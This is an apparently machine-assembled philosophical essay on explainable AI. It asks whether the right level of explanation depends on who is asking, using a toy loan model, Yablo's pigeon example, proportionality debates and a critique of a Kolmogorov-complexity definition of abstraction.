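# The right level of explanation in explainable AI, and whether it depends on who is asking

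## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to people. It exists largely because modern systems learn from data, so their developers can read every number inside them and still not know why a particular input led to a particular output. An explanation of such an output can be one sentence, a page of rules, or the full list of computations behind it. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes one of these the right explanation to give. Some think it depends only on facts about the system, while others think it also depends on who will receive the explanation, what that person already knows and what they want it for.

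Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and three people ask why. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. The loan officer has to justify the refusal and wants to check that it makes sense for an applicant like this one. The auditor cares less about this applicant than about whether the model's decisions across thousands of applicants break the law.

Lending is a stock example in this literature, and writers usually give each party a different explanation. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, introduced an open-source IBM toolkit of explanation methods and matched the methods to people. The loan officer gets a method that retrieves similar past applicants. The applicant gets one that finds which features of the application prevented approval, and a bank executive gets a simpler model that approximates the whole system. Zednik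 (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds an examiner, who needs to find out whether the model has learned to connect a foreign place of birth with high risk. Zednik says the applicant may need to learn that a low income counted against them, but not how the software encodes income. All these assignments come from reflection on what each role involves, not from experiments with applicants or examiners.

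### A loan model with sixteen kinds of applicant

A small example makes the disagreement easier to see. A model sorts applicants into four income bands and four debt bands, each numbered 1 to 4, which gives 16 equally likely types of applicant. It approves applicants whose income band is at least as high as their debt band, except those with income 4 and debt 4. So it approves 9 types and refuses 7.

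| | Debt 1 | Debt 2 | Debt 3 | Debt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1 | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Income 2 | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Income 3 | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| Income 4 | approve | approve | approve | refuse |

Someone who wants to describe this model can do it more or less coarsely, and the coarser descriptions get some types wrong:

| Description of the model | Types it gets wrong, out of 16 |
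|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 7 (every refusal) |
| Approves income band 3 and above | 5 |
| Approves when income band is at least debt band | 1 (income 4, debt 4) |
| The same rule, with its exception | 0 |

Suppose the refused applicant is in income band 2 and debt band 3. "Approves income band 3 and above" gives the correct verdict on this case but is poor advice. An applicant who followed it would look for a better-paid job, when paying off enough debt to reach debt band 2 would also have worked. The income-and-debt rule without its exception shows both routes, and it is wrong about only one type of customer, which doesn't include this applicant. An auditor might care about exactly that type, since a bank should be able to justify turning away people in its top income band. The two camps disagree on questions such as whether this makes the rule without the exception the right one for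 the applicant, or only a handy approximation to the right one.

### Three things people mean by "level"

In philosophy of science, the explanandum is the fact that needs explaining, and the explanans is what someone offers to explain it. In an example from Hu (2021), *Hempel on scientific understanding*, the explanandum is "Baby Jane has Down's syndrome". The explanans is that her cells have three copies of chromosome 21 and that any infant whose cells have three copies has the syndrome. In the loan case, the explanandum is the refusal, and each of the four descriptions, together with the applicant's two bands, is a candidate explanans. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use the term "explainees" for the people who receive an explanation.

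"Level" is a more ambiguous word. It can mean the granularity of the variables. Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, plus a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. A driver can treat the colour of a traffic light as a variable with the values red, amber and green, while someone building the light is better off with a measure of wavelength. Similarly, income band is coarser than income in euros. Floridi ties the choice of observables to a purpose. For example, those that suit tasting a wine are useless for ordering a case of it.

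It can also mean the amount of detail. The loan rule uses the same two variables at the same granularity with or without its exception, but the version with the exception includes more detail. Sokol and Flach, following earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues, separate two ways an understanding can fall short. It may lack completeness, meaning it doesn't carry over to other cases, or soundness, meaning it oversimplifies the case at hand. They think the right balance depends on the observer.

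"Level" can also mean the stage of analysis, which the neuroscientist David Marr divided into a system's goal, its algorithm and its hardware. The stage is separate from how fine the description is, since an engineer can describe the goal of a loan model in forty pages and its hardware in one line. The dispute over the right level of explanation is about how fine or coarse the explanans should be, which includes both granularity and detail. Marr's stages are relevant only when someone argues that a person's question determines the stage and that the stage then determines the variables.

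Accuracy alone doesn't determine which variables an explanation should use. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, discuss an image classifier that recognises coffee. If it recognises both darker and lighter cups, "dark brown" is too specific a description of what it responds to, and "brown" is better. "Rounded shapes" also fits the pictures but is probably too general. All three descriptions may be true of a given picture, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the variables problem.

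The loan model has the problem too, even among descriptions that make no errors. Its rule with one exception gives the same decisions on all 16 types as a second rule, which refuses everyone in debt band 4 and approves the rest when income is at least as high as debt. The customer with income 4 and debt 4, who is the exception to the first rule, falls under a general policy about heavy debt in the second.

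Whether one rule is more faithful to the model than the other depends on which of two kinds of faithfulness is meant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. Both loan rules are behaviourally faithful. If the bank's software compares income with debt and then looks for the special case, only the rule with the exception matches its steps; if the software screens out debt band 4 first, only the other rule does. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, keep the distinction and add that faithfulness is relative to a chosen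 set of inputs and can be approximate. Someone must therefore still choose which inputs matter and how much error to allow, even when the facts about the model are known.

### The field's usual starting point

Most work in XAI assumes that the audience matters. The best-known statement of this view is by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions to the field. They define an explainable AI as one that, "given an audience", "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

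Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. In their view, both what counts as clear and the details or reasons depend on the audience. The claim about clarity is hard to dispute, because something can only be clear to somebody. The claim about details is the controversial one, and they assert it more than they argue for it. Someone who believes in a single right level of explanation can accept that some people will find the right details unclear, but deny that this changes which details are right.

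In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class logistic regression, a simple statistical model, as transparent, but note that it may still need charts when the audience isn't expert. They also list nine goals that people pursue through explainability, including fairness, trustworthiness and privacy, and assign each to its main audiences. Only informativeness is assigned to every audience. Yet they also think researchers could objectively measure how far a model's internals can be explained, which leaves a little room for the view that explainability doesn't depend on the audience.

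Work published in 2026 still assumes that the right explanation depends on who is asking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises much of the field but assigns developers insight into the algorithm, domain experts an account of behaviour that fits their professional standards, and end-users something they can act on. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes a software design pattern with separate views for engineers, decision-makers and community members, linked to one shared body of evidence. This position is more guarded than it may look, because only the presentation varies with the audience.

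### Explaining, explaining well, and being understood

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people confuse three properties: being an explanation, being a good explanation and being understood. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish them using a neural network that grades breast density in mammograms. The network's classification of an image follows by deduction from all of the network's weights, the numbers that encode the image and the rule that the most probable class wins. Under one standard philosophical account, this deduction is an explanation, although no radiologist could follow it and it may therefore be a bad one.

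Others refuse to separate the properties. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) quotes Mueller and colleagues, who hold that an explanation is an interaction between what someone offers and the learner's knowledge, situation and goals, and that being an explanation is not a property of a text or diagram. On this view, the list of weights would explain nothing to the radiologist.

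Nearly everyone agrees that whether an explanation is understood depends on the person. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, even define understanding by certain abilities that people have. The serious disagreement is about whether an explanation's being good also depends on the person, and in particular whether being at the right level is part of being good or only part of being understood. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation, like a mathematical proof, is good or bad regardless of who reads it. He also held that explanations aim at understanding, which differs between readers, and critics have called these two views inconsistent. Hu tries to reconcile them by defining a good explanation as one that would give understanding to ideal scientists, who can follow any argument and apply any theory.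 This is neat, but it puts an audience back into the definition, though an imaginary one. An ideal scientist could also follow the rule with its exception and the full table of 16 verdicts equally well, so it's not obvious that this audience would favour either level.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, more practically suggests assessing truth and understanding separately. For example, physics teachers start with Newton rather than relativity. The Newtonian account is less true but gives students a better understanding, and a teacher can assess both before deciding what to teach.

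### How strong a claim independence is

To say that the right level doesn't depend on the explainee can mean at least three things of very different strength.

In the most modest version, the level depends only on a person's role, so there might be one level for all applicants and another for all auditors. Zednik uses this version without defending it. He acknowledges in a footnote that people in the same role differ in background knowledge, training and preferences, but sets those differences aside.

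A bolder version is that one level is right for all human audiences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi sometimes write as if this were so. They conjecture that the algorithms inside neural networks that generalise well are "human-understandable", meaning understandable to humans in general. But they don't argue that all humans need the same level, and Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, state that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities.

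The strongest version covers any audience, human or not. Lemeire and Buijsman offer a definition of this kind, which refers to a classifier, a set of inputs and the length of computer programs, but not to an explainee.

Each version implies the weaker ones, so all three would be false if two applicants needed different levels. A difference between applicants and auditors would not count against the claim about roles.

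Such cases may not show that the right level of explanation depends on who is asking. The applicant asks why the model refused this application, while the auditor asks why it refuses the types of application it does. These are different explananda, and no one on either side of the debate expects a single explanans to serve for both. In *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward and Ross (2021) suggest that a theory of explanation is thoroughly pragmatic if some dependence on context remains even after the context has been made explicit. By that standard, the relevant evidence would be two people who ask the same question, spelled out in full, and still need different levels of explanation. Much of the evidence cited for audience-dependence isn't of this kind.

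Five views compete over what fixes the level:

1. The causal dependencies in the system fix it, because an explanation should cite causes that are neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires, a demand that philosophers call proportionality.
2. The shortest description fixes it: Lemeire and Buijsman recommend the variables that keep an explanation as short as possible, and they measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a given universal computer.
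3. The explanation is there in the model whoever asks, and only understanding varies, a position for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi and, on different grounds, Erasmus and colleagues supply the arguments.
4. The listener's knowledge and decisions fix it, a view that draws on Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, who ground causal explanation in a theory of conversation.
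5. A role or a question fixes it, as in Zednik's framework, so that the level varies between applicants and auditors but not from one applicant to the next.

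## First view: the causal dependencies fix the level

On this view, an explanation should cite whatever the outcome depended on, and that would be the same if nobody had asked. The stock example is about a pigeon. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who used it in 1992. Someone has trained the pigeon to peck at red targets of any shade and at no other colour. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Suppose it would also have pecked if someone had tickled or fed it. Here are three explanations of the peck:

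1. The target was scarlet.
2. The target was red.
3. The target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone fed it.

Philosophers who discuss the case generally think the second explanation is best. The first includes a detail that made no difference, and the third gives nobody much information about what happened. Who is asking seems irrelevant, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too, whether a vet or a child wants to know why.

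The refusal of the loan applicant with income 2 and debt 3 can be explained in similar ways. "Income band 2 and debt band 3" resembles scarlet. "Income band below debt band" covers six of the seven refused types and resembles red. "Income band below debt band, or both in band 4" covers all seven, but it's less obvious whether it resembles red or the list that includes tickling.

### A cause that is just enough

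Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, gives a test for proportionality, the requirement that a cause be just enough for its effect. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A proportional cause must screen off every more detailed candidate that contains it, and nothing it contains may screen it off. Scarlet contains red, as guzzling hemlock contains drinking it. If the target had been red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet is not a proportional cause. The vaguer "coloured" does not screen off red, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue target.

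Yablo used the test to address a problem about minds. Suppose someone in pain winces, and would still have winced if their brain had realised the pain differently. The pain is then a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the exact brain state. The same reasoning would favour explaining a neural network's output by a feature the network responds to rather than by a list of its activations, as long as other activations carrying that feature would have led to the same output.

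Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with saying that the scarlet colour caused the peck. According to the Brains Blog, Yablo thinks the claim is false. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reads Yablo's 1992 paper differently, and himself counts the claim as true but inferior. The disagreement matters for AI systems because if overly detailed explanations are false, nobody should receive them, but if they are true but inferior, it makes sense to ask whether they are inferior for everyone.

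Woodward works within interventionism, the view that one variable causes another if some change made to the first alone would change the second. Of the many claims that pass this test, Woodward prefers those that more fully show the dependencies that hold for the effect. A claim can fall short by including a dependency that doesn't exist or by omitting one that does. If "scarlet" means scarlet as opposed to not scarlet, the first explanation omits the fact that the pigeon also pecks at crimson, whereas "red as opposed to not red" omits nothing about how the peck depends on colour.

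An earlier version of Woodward's principle also required every difference in the cause to make a difference to the effect. He dropped this requirement after a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. There seems to be nothing wrong with saying that Y was 6 because X was 3. But without the requirement, a colour chart that lists every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it explains the pecking as well as "red" does. Woodward accepts this and says only that the chart is less economical. His principle therefore limits how coarse an explanation may be but not how fine.

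Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, tries to get limits in both directions. He calls one explanation more abstract than another when the second's explanans entails the first's but not vice versa. Scarlet entails red, and red entails "red or tickled or fed", so the third explanation is the most abstract. He then adds two principles:

- **Exhaustivity.** An explanation is better if it also gets right what would have happened in alternative circumstances, meaning ones that exclude those its rival covers. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, so red beats scarlet. A target can be red while someone tickles the pigeon, so the principle doesn't favour the third explanation over the second.
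- **Specificity.** If an explanation offers several conditions joined by "or", and changing only one of them would have prevented the outcome, it is better to cite just that one. A different colour would have prevented the peck. Stopping the tickling would not, because nobody was tickling the pigeon. So red beats the third explanation.

### Taking away what made no difference

In his 2008 book *Depth*, the philosopher Michael Strevens starts with a full causal account that guarantees the outcome, then removes details or makes them less specific for as long as the account still guarantees it. The details he can't remove are the ones that made a difference to the outcome, and they leave the explanation at a middle level.

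For the loan, the full account includes the applicant's income in euros, the computer and the hour. The refusal follows without the computer or the hour, so both are left out. Bands replace exact amounts, and "income below debt" replaces the two bands. The exception for band 4 is also left out, since the refusal follows from the fact that this model refuses everyone whose income is below their debt.

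"Income below debt, or both in band 4" would also guarantee the refusal, and it is looser still. To limit this loosening, Strevens requires a cited condition to be cohesive: the different ways of meeting it must produce the outcome by similar causal processes. If the bank's software handles the exception in a separate step, the looser condition isn't cohesive and the subtraction stops at "income below debt". The software's steps would then determine the level of explanation. This is about the strongest case for the view, because the level doesn't depend on what the applicant knows or plans.

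Strevens treats communication as secondary for a related reason. He takes an explanation to be a set of causal facts that scientists discover, and he thinks telling someone about them explains only because it passes those facts on. Someone who thinks the right level depends on the audience could accept this and still doubt that removing the details that make no difference always leads to a single level.

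### Depth in explainable AI

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies the interventionist account to AI. He says an explanation of a model's output must give a generalisation that is correct, within some margin of error, for the actual input and for at least one other input that produces a different output. On this account, the causes are the model's inputs, even where the model reverses the real-world causal order.

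Many XAI methods offer a single counterfactual instead, such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan". Buijsman thinks a counterfactual explains only when it hints at a generalisation. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and someone says the window would have survived if the Earth had been heavier. That may well be true, but it's baffling until the listener realises that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball down before it reached the glass. Similarly, an applicant who hears only about a higher income will guess at the general rule and may get it wrong.

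Buijsman gives three criteria for how deeply a generalisation explains. The first is how abstract its variables are, subject to a version of Blanchard's demand for specificity. He cites a classifier that mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" probably explains the mistake better than a list of yellow pixels, because a different set of yellow pixels would presumably have had the same effect. The second is breadth, which includes how many models the generalisation covers. One network recognised tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers in the photo, because anglers in the training photos were usually holding the fish. If the explanation is that the network relied on an irrelevant feature correlated with the right answer, it also covers a hiring system that rejects women for engineering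 jobs. The third is accuracy, which Buijsman measures by prediction error.

A complete list of a model's inputs and outputs is perfectly accurate, but Buijsman thinks it is a poor explanation because its variables are not abstract and it does not apply to any other model.

### The four loan descriptions

"Approves everyone" doesn't explain the applicant's refusal at all, because it wrongly predicts approval. "Approves income band 3 and above" meets Buijsman's minimum because it correctly predicts both the refusal and that an applicant in income band 3 with the same debt would get the loan. But it makes five errors, so it does badly on accuracy.

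Abstractness ranks only some of these rules. Buijsman's definition, like Blanchard's, depends on which conditions imply which others. Having an income below band 3 doesn't imply having an income below one's debt (take income 2 and debt 1), and the reverse doesn't hold either (income 3 and debt 4), so the definition can't rank the income rule against the income-and-debt rule. It can rank the income-and-debt rule against the version with the exception. Anyone whose income is below their debt meets the condition "income below debt, or both in band 4", but not vice versa, so the longer rule is more abstract. It is also more accurate. Two of Buijsman's criteria therefore favour keeping the exception, while Strevens's procedure dropped it, at least for software that handles it separately. The two philosophers disagree about the level even though neither has mentioned an audience.

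Breadth can pull the other way. Buijsman suggests averaging a generalisation's errors over all the models under consideration. Suppose two other banks use the income-and-debt rule with no exception:

| Description | Wrong about the first bank, out of 16 | Wrong about all three banks, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 7 | 19 |
| Approves income band 3 and above | 5 | 13 |
| Approves when income band is at least debt band | 1 | 1 |
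| The same rule, with its exception | 0 | 2 |

The exception improves the explanation if only the first bank counts and makes it worse if all three do. Buijsman says the models should be relevant to the one under study, but leaves defining relevance to later work. A regulator comparing lenders would presumably include all three banks, and the applicant only one. Buijsman also gives no weights for trading one criterion against another. He says a smaller decision tree might explain more than a larger, somewhat more accurate one, but he doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up.

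### Who chooses the variables?

All these criteria compare explanations whose variables someone has already chosen. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionists have no good way to choose variables, because they count anything that can take two values as one.

Her first example is a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable matches the effect perfectly, and it meets Woodward's earlier version of proportionality as well as red does. Some XAI tools produce explanations roughly like this. Buijsman discusses one called LORE, which can report that a model refused a young clerk with an income of 800 and would have accepted one with an income above 900. The explanation doesn't cover the incomes in between.

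The obvious repair is to require that the variable cover every circumstance that might bring about the effect, but this makes "red or tickled or fed" a better explanation than "red". Franklin-Hall gives the example of a shortage of rabbits, which an ecologist would explain by a rise in the number of foxes. Under the repaired principle, the ecologist would have to cite foxes or floods or hunters or rabbit influenza or an earthquake.

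She also considers stability as a counterweight, which is higher when fewer background conditions have to hold. Red needs light and a working optic nerve, while the long list needs those plus whatever food and tickling require, so red is more stable. But someone can write the conditions into the variable itself, as in "red in good light with a healthy optic nerve, or food with enough air to carry the smell, or …", and the resulting unwieldy variable has all the virtues under consideration.

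Franklin-Hall sees two ways to restrict the variables, and doubts both. Philosophers could allow only metaphysically natural properties, but they would probably just copy whatever scientists already use. Or they could appeal to human interests, as John Campbell does in preferring variables that people can currently manipulate, but the right level would then change with the available instruments. Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* proposes instead that complete explanations cite the aspects of a cause that are most abstract and do most to make the outcome stable.

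Blanchard proposes his two principles in reply to her. "Red" contains all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and more. The long list doesn't contain all the information in "red", because it doesn't show that changing the colour alone would have been enough. Woodward replies that colour and tickling are separate variables, since an experimenter could blindfold the pigeon and still get a peck by tickling it. A diagram that lumps the causes together leaves this out, so it shows fewer of the dependencies than one with a separate arrow for each cause.

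These replies handle the pigeon example, but they rely on a prior sense of which conditions exclude each other and which are separate. Lemeire and Buijsman use description length partly because they think Blanchard's criteria still allow artificial colours such as "redow", meaning red or yellow.

The two error-free loan rules raise a similar worry. In "income below debt, or both in band 4", the two halves exclude each other, so Blanchard would treat them as alternatives and approve of citing both. In "income below debt, or debt in band 4", the halves overlap, since someone with income 1 and debt 4 meets both. They therefore look like separate conditions, and Blanchard's specificity principle favours dropping "debt in band 4" for an applicant whose debt is 3. Blanchard holds that it doesn't matter how one divides up the extra conditions. He is right about tickling and feeding, but here it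 does seem to matter. Woodward's better answer is to look inside the software and see which steps someone could disable separately. That is a fact about the model, although a method that uses only inputs and outputs can't find it.

### Whether an audience has slipped in

Woodward admits that his principle applies only once someone has chosen what to explain, and that this choice comes from outside the system. He says it introduces "a kind of interest or goal relativity" that no theory of explanation can avoid. Blanchard likewise thinks that a list of every cause is a good answer to "Why do pigeons peck?" but a bad answer to "Why did this pigeon peck?". Neither concession makes the level depend on the audience, because only the question changes.

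Blanchard's case against the third explanation is harder to make without considering who is listening. He objects that it suggests that stopping a tickle might have prevented the peck. Someone who watched the experiment and knows that nobody tickled or fed the pigeon wouldn't be misled. His other objection, that the third explanation lacks information that "red" supplies, holds for any reader. But the person who watched can fill in that information, so it isn't clear why its absence should matter to them.

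In another case, Blanchard openly makes what the speaker should say depend on what the listener knows. Two members of a lab both know that the stimuli in the room are a red triangle and a red square. If one asks why the pigeon pecked, Blanchard thinks the other should mention the red triangle rather than just a red stimulus. This is weak evidence that the right level of explanation depends on the listener, though, because both phrases refer to the same object and the cause is still its being red.

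Buijsman deliberately leaves out the questioner's background knowledge and says that adding it would not change the logic of explanation. But he would test explanations by whether they help users predict a model's output. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but it would support more than one level if users with different backgrounds predicted best with different rules.

Woodward's account is open to the objection that whether an explanation "exhibits" a dependency depends on who is reading it. He compares only explanations that somebody can produce, which excludes any derivation of share prices from particle physics. He says that people needn't be able to follow an explanation for it to count. But by "exhibit" he means giving information from which one can read off the dependency, and he supports his claim that "red" does this with psychological research on how people understand causal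 sentences.

If the reader can be ideal, the restriction makes little difference for AI. Nobody can derive share prices from physics, but an engineer can print every computation behind a loan refusal. Under Woodward's principle, that printout would rank equally with the short rule, and the only remaining objections to it would be its length and the trouble a person would have using it.

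## Second view: the shortest description fixes the level

A printout of every computation behind a loan refusal is a bad explanation mostly because it is so long. Lemeire and Buijsman use length to choose the level of explanation. They think people abstract to simplify their descriptions, so the right level of abstraction should be the one that gives the simplest description.

The argument starts with a pigeon that pecks at red and yellow targets. Someone could explain a peck by saying that the target was redow (red or yellow). Lemeire and Buijsman expect most people to prefer an explanation that keeps red and yellow apart, but they argue that Blanchard's principles favour redow. Every red target is redow, so redow is more abstract. The demand for specificity doesn't count against redow, because it applies to conditions that someone could vary separately, and nobody can make a target yellow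 while keeping it red.

Banning every variable that combines alternatives with an "or" would exclude redow, but it would also exclude useful variables such as brightness. If the pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow targets, "the target was brightly coloured" seems a better explanation than a list of the colours, although it also groups several colours together. Lemeire and Buijsman think the difference is that brightness has a single test. The HSV colour system, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value, gives brightness as one number (the value). Redow has no such number, so one has to check the target for red and then for yellow.

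### Turning length into a definition

They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity. For a string *x* of 0s and 1s, it is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes a chosen universal computer *U* print *x* and stop:

K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

A string of 1,000 random bits has a complexity of around 1,000, because the program has to contain the string. A string of the same length that repeats 0001 has a much lower complexity, because the program can be "print 0001 250 times". The complexity of a set is the length of the shortest program that can tell whether any given input belongs to it. For a set picked at random, that program has to list the members, but it can usually be shorter if the members have something in common.

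The definition of the right level then has several steps. A set *S* is K-decomposable if two different, non-empty subsets *A* and *B* together make up *S*, and

K(*S*) = K(*A*) + K(*B* given *A*), up to a constant.

"Given *A*" means that the program for *B* can reuse the shortest program for *A*. So a set is K-decomposable when its shortest description in two parts is no longer than its shortest description as a whole. "Red or tickled or fed" is K-decomposable because its shortest description is already three separate tests. According to Lemeire and Buijsman, the set of all squares is not. Splitting it into small and large squares, for example, would add a size threshold to the description.

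They call a variable uniform if its set is not K-decomposable. Scarlet, red and colour are all uniform, so uniformity alone doesn't determine the level. To explain why a classifier outputs yes for a particular input, they look for a uniform set that contains that input and no inputs for which the output is no. The set must also be maximal, meaning that no larger set meets the same conditions. That set gives the optimal explanation.

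To decide which variables should describe the set, they use a matching definition for overlaps. A set is K-composable if it is the overlap of two sets, neither of which contains the other, and if describing those two sets takes no more information than describing the overlap. The set of big red rectangles is the overlap of big things, red things and rectangles, so size, colour and shape are its optimal variables. The rule that neither set may contain the other prevents "rectangle" from being split further into "quadrilateral" and something else.

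For the original pigeon, the definition selects red. Scarlet is uniform but covers fewer of the targets that the pigeon pecks at, and "coloured" includes blue targets, which the pigeon ignores. If the pigeon had pecked only at scarlet targets, scarlet would have been right. For the pigeon that pecks at red and yellow, redow splits into red and yellow, so the optimal explanation of a peck at a red target is that the target was red. "Brightly coloured" doesn't split and is a better explanation than the list. Unlike Woodward's principle, the definition is meant to set limits in both directions.

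It also seems to give a definite answer for the loan applicant with income 2 and debt 3. An explanation of a refusal may cover only refused types, which rules out "income below band 3", since the model approves people with income 2 and debt 1. "Income below debt" covers no approved types but misses one refused type. Adding that type seems to produce a set that splits into a rule and an exception, so the explanation should stop at "income below debt". Strevens's procedure could stop there too, whereas two of Buijsman's own earlier criteria favoured keeping the exception.

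Sometimes more than one explanation qualifies. An applicant with income 1 and debt 4 belongs both to the set of applicants whose income is below their debt and to the set whose debt is in band 4. The model refuses everyone in either set, both sets look uniform, and neither contains the other. Lemeire and Buijsman ask for a maximal set rather than the largest one, so they can accept either explanation.

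### Decision trees and chessboards

Lemeire and Buijsman use the definition to assess a common XAI method, which approximates a model with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input. A tree works perfectly for the pigeon that pecks at red and yellow. The first question is whether the target is red and, if it isn't, the second is whether it is yellow. A "yes" to either question leads to one of the optimal explanations.

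A chessboard is harder for a tree to describe, because a tree that picks out the black squares one at a time is very large. A program can use the board's regularity, since a square is black when its row and column numbers add up to an even number. Lemeire and Buijsman distinguish such patterns from constraints, such as a limit on size, which trees handle well. Being a rectangle is a pattern in the pixels of an image, and they think no short tree of conditions on pixels can describe it. They point to trees that compare an image with typical examples as one way around this.

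The loan model's small pattern can be described in three words, "income below debt", but a tree that could test only one band at a time would have to follow the diagonal of the table step by step. A method that can produce only trees may therefore give a long explanation of a simple model, and the length then reflects the method. This is useful for anyone designing explanations to know, and it doesn't depend on the details of the definition.

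### What "up to a constant" leaves open

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages, there is a constant *c* such that the complexities of every string in the two languages differ by at most *c*. This is because a program written in one language can run in the other with a fixed-length interpreter in front of it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where one constant covers all strings.

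The constant matters little for long strings. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would leave the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Bauwens and colleagues are less hopeful and suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters on early home computers. For short strings, *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem".

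The definition of K-decomposability includes the words "up to a constant", which matters because explanations are usually short. Any single set meets this condition, because any two numbers differ by some constant (5 and 500 differ by 495). The condition is restrictive only when the same constant must work for a whole family of sets.

Even then the definition doesn't work as Lemeire and Buijsman intend. Any set with at least two members can be put in order and split into its first member and the rest. The same short programs pick out these parts for every set, so a description of the whole set can be turned into a description of both parts by adding a fixed length. By an additivity rule that Lemeire and Buijsman state, describing one part and then the other given the first takes the same length as describing the pair, again up to a constant. So the descriptions of the two parts are together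 no longer than that of the whole, up to a constant, and every set with two or more members is K-decomposable. Only sets with one member are uniform. The optimal explanation of a peck would then be that the pigeon saw exactly the target it saw, which is even more specific than "scarlet".

They clearly mean something stricter than this, because they count the length that a size threshold adds to the description of squares, a difference that "up to a constant" would allow them to ignore. The natural fix is to choose a particular language and say how many extra bits are too many. But the general theory doesn't help with numbers this small. Bauwens and colleagues report that John Tromp, using a very compact universal machine, proved one direction of the additivity rule with a constant of 1,876 bits, while the loan model's verdicts on all 16 types take up only 16 bits.

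### A language with "redow" in it

Once someone has to choose a language, the verdict on redow can be reversed by the choice. Suppose for simplicity that every red target is darker than every yellow one, and count words instead of bits:

| Targets | Language with "red" and "yellow" | Language with "redow", "dark" and "light" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | "red" (1 word) | "dark redow" (2 words) |
| Yellow | "yellow" (1 word) | "light redow" (2 words) |
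| Red and yellow | "red or yellow" (3 words) | "redow" (1 word) |

In the language with "red" and "yellow", describing the parts takes two words and describing the whole takes three. The only difference is the word "or", so if the definition allows a difference of one word, redow is K-decomposable. In the other language, the whole takes one word and the parts take three, two for "dark redow" and one to swap "dark" for "light". Redow is therefore uniform, for the same reason that squares were, and it becomes the optimal explanation of a peck at a red target. If the definition allowed a difference of two words, redow would be K-decomposable in both languages, but squares would also split into small and large ones.

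Redow is less artificial than it looks. In *Red and Yellow*, Kay and Maffi count 15 languages in a sample of 120 that have a single basic colour term covering both red and yellow, against 98 that have a separate term for each. They treat the combined term as a union of two primary colours, based on a theory of colour vision. This might support the verdict on redow, but it would do so by appealing to how humans see, and the definition was not supposed to depend on the audience.

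The problem also affects brightness, the variable that Lemeire and Buijsman contrast with redow. In HSV, brightness is the largest of a colour's red, green and blue values, so "brightness above 200" means "red above 200, or green above 200, or blue above 200". Many image classifiers receive these three values for each pixel, so in terms of their inputs, brightness is also a list joined by "or".

The exception in the loan model similarly disappears if the language has a short term for "capped income", which equals the income band except that band 4 counts as band 3. The model refuses exactly those applicants whose debt band is higher than their capped income. This one comparison covers all seven refused types, so there is no exception left to drop. The optimal explanation for the applicant with income 2 and debt 3 now also covers the type with income 4 and debt 4.

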